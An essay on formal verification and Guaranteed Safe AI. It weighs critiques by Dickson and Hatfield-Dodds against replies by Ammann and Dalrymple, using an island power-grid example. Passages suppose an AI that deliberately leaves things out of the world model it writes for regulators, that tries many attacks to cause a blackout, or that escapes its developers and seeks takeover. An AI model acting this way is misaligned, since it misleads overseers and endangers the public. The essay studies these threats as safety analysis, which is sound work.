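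Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the choice between a promise of perfection and a rough guess a false dichotomy. A verifier can prove, for example, that the chance of a subsystem overheating is at most 1%. This corrects Dickson's claim that most proponents hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. But the proof holds only relative to a model, and once engineers account for their doubt about that model, the result is an estimate, as Dickson says. An estimate of one in a million that included this doubt would be very useful, so the important disagreement is whether anyone could justify one.

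Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a developer with a world model and a proof still has to convince people that the model matches reality, so the proof only shifts the problem to the model. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but would rather have developers spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

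This seems right for threats that nobody has listed, because a proof cannot find them, but a world model does help with listed threats. Suppose the island's engineers list 20 things that may or may not happen in a storm. There are about a million combinations, and a team working by hand will examine a few dozen. A verifier can check them all and may find that three minor faults cause a blackout when they coincide.

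### Assumptions on the page

Ammann repeats the reply that every safety method relies on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. She adds that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions than other methods, or more contentious ones.

Writing assumptions down makes them easier to check. An engineer who reads "at most 30% of inverters disconnect" knows what to measure. But every world model also assumes that nothing outside it matters to the specification, and that assumption isn't written as a separate line that an engineer could check. It failed on the football evenings, even though every written equation about the ovens could have been right.

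Dalrymple and colleagues also make the stronger claim that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then it is presumably impossible to ensure this by any means. Statistical tests are a partial counterexample. Developers who run a cautious controller for years and count the failures can bound its failure rate without an accurate model of why it fails, though the developers must assume that the future will resemble the past. If that assumption counts as a world model, then every method relies on one, and the claim gives no reason to prefer a detailed mathematical model.

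### Uncertainty inside the model

Dickson's demand for complete data seems excessive if a model can leave some details unspecified. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model can be true without being exact, and it may be all that the proof needs. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the springs had no certified error bound, and suggests that a run-time monitor could detect when they no longer matched the real rubber.

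Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated the point about starting data. In a footnote, they say that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations, with conservative allowances for uncertainty. Dickson complains that the paper offers no solution. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose an approach, but they do not show how wide the allowances must be.

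Whether the reply works depends on that width. "Below 50 degrees" is a useful limit if a safety valve enforces it, but only a guess if it is the highest reading so far. One critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that engineers can build models wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. Another reply to Ammann's post raises the question of how anybody would do this for human psychology, since Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that might exploit it.

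"Risible" is too strong in the case of engineered equipment, because manufacturers publish limits and test for them. The objection is hard to answer for psychology. If the model allows a person to react to a message in any way, any message might lead to any harm, and the verifier has to reject them all. To approve any message, the engineers must rule out some reactions, but they have no published limits for people.

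The same critic thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes there is a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but a model-relative guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough, and a monitor checks part of that condition. Engineers who install a monitor are in effect admitting that the probability of model error is above zero.

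The engineers could also include their doubt in the model as an event called "this model is inadequate", with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a blackout as its result. The certificate would then cover the total risk. But the 1 in 10,000 would be an assumption that the verifier doesn't check, like the 30% limit. The proof would show that the engineers had added the risks correctly, and the regulator would still have to ask where the 1 in 10,000 came from.

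### The capability argument

Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a fair answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model, since the same chaos would ruin the AI's plans, but it does not answer Dickson, whose doubts are about the near term. Dangerous capability is also weaker evidence of an accurate world model than it seems, because an AI system can act reliably by correcting its mistakes as it goes, much as a cyclist stays upright without predicting every bump in the road.

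An attacker can also succeed despite many failures. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 independent ways to attack the island's grid, each with a 1% chance of success, and failed attempts have no consequences for it. It will almost certainly succeed at least once, even though its predictions for most of the attacks were wrong. The engineers need a model that covers every weakness the controller might run into, because the attacker needs only one to cause a blackout.

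Even if a dangerous AI system does contain an accurate model, humans don't necessarily have one, because the model might be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues plan to model human behaviour as a list of what people might do, which gives up accuracy to stay readable. They say a model with both qualities would amount to an artificial general intelligence. The capability argument therefore supports the possibility of an accurate model, but not necessarily one that people can audit, as the safety plan requires.

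Even an accurate model would not come with a figure for its error. Imagine an AI system that has traded electricity profitably for ten years and now writes out its world model in readable equations. Its profits are good evidence that it predicts prices well, but poor evidence that it models transformers accurately, because transformers hardly affected its trades. A regulator who suspects that the AI wants to cause a blackout also has reason to suspect that it deliberately left something out of the equations.

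The argument is better as a forecast. AI systems that understand the world well may help people write much better models than they could alone. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that even an AI as able as human experts would add little to modelling, because such experts have already spent millions of hours on it. That reasoning is weak now that AI agents have formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, since it shows that the human hours spent on a task are a poor guide to how long AI will need. Still, better models would lower the model doubt, but we wouldn't know how much remained.

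### Narrower targets

Tegmark and Omohundro make some of the strongest claims in this literature. They envision an AI that designs biochemicals and produces only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose much more modest guarantees, including DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that simulating entire human bodies has little to do with these proposals.

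The modest version of the DNA guarantee can be proved without modeling biology. A synthesizer could compare each order with a list of approved sequences and refuse everything else. The proof would cover only whether the machine follows the list, so the relevant model errors would be those about the comparison program, the chip and the tamper sensors. Biologists would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and whether someone could join two harmless ones into a dangerous one after synthesis. Restricting the machine to a list is still a real gain, because a committee can be very cautious about a short list.

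Recent projects have moved in the same direction. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, which ARIA funds through its 2026 cybersecurity call. The team wants machine-checked guarantees for the software that serves language models to their users. Such software often handles several customers' queries on one processor, and failing to keep them apart could expose private data. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify hardening infrastructure far beyond what would otherwise be worth the cost. For example, an AI system that escaped its developers might find it harder to take over if the power grid were well defended.

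A stated probability of model error has a clearer meaning when a proof covers thousands of identical servers, because people can count how often the proof's assumptions fail, at least while nobody is attacking the servers.

In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey was about whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. These experts are well placed to judge that, but even a unanimous yes would be weak evidence about power grids or epidemics, because people who verify operating systems have seldom had to estimate things like what share of an island's inverters will disconnect.

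### Using numbers without believing them

Engineers can sometimes compare the doubt about two proofs without knowing how large either doubt is. Suppose the proof for one controller assumes that at most 30% of the inverters disconnect, and the proof for another assumes at most 60%, with everything else the same. Whenever the 30% assumption is true, so is the 60% one, so the doubt about the second proof can be no greater than the doubt about the first, whatever probabilities anybody assigns. If the two proofs certify the same bound, the regulator should prefer the second controller's certificate. This reasoning fails when one proof depends on an assumption about the inverters and the other on an assumption about the battery, because neither assumption implies the other.

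Rough numbers can also help engineers decide what to check next. Suppose they estimate the chance of a model error at 1 in 100 for the inverter limit, 1 in 1,000 for the transformer and 1 in 10,000 for the control software. The inverters account for 90% of the total, so the engineers should survey them first. They should still do so if all three figures are ten times too low. But this order could be wrong if the errors go in opposite directions, for instance if the inverter figure is ten times too high and the transformer figure ten times too low.

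Another option is to publish the certified bound with its assumptions and give no overall probability. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis on autonomous systems, takes this position and warns that its guarantees hold in an ideal model and matter in reality only as far as the model describes reality well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging formal evidence partly by whether the verified model corresponds to the working system and whether readers can trace the assumptions. It treats expert judgement as a separate kind of evidence, with its uncertainty stated.

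Cryptographers have long worked like this. They prove that a code is secure if, say, nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, and they don't attach a probability to that condition. It helps that thousands of systems rely on the same few conditions, which mathematicians have spent decades trying to refute. But nobody outside the island has a reason to test its inverter limit. People may also forget the conditions, as some seem to have forgotten their doubt at Sizewell B.

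Leaving out the probability passes the decision to the regulator, who still has to approve or refuse the controller. The regulator may not need a precise figure to do this. Suppose the controller would save £2 million of diesel a year, a blackout would cost £50 million, and the old controller almost never caused one. On cost alone, the new controller is worth having if its yearly risk of a blackout is below 4%. The regulator then only has to judge whether the total risk is below that threshold, and engineers with a modest track record can help with that. If the possible harm were a catastrophe costing £2 trillion, the same saving would justify a yearly risk of at most one in a million, and no forecaster has a track record that could support such a figure for a one-off model.
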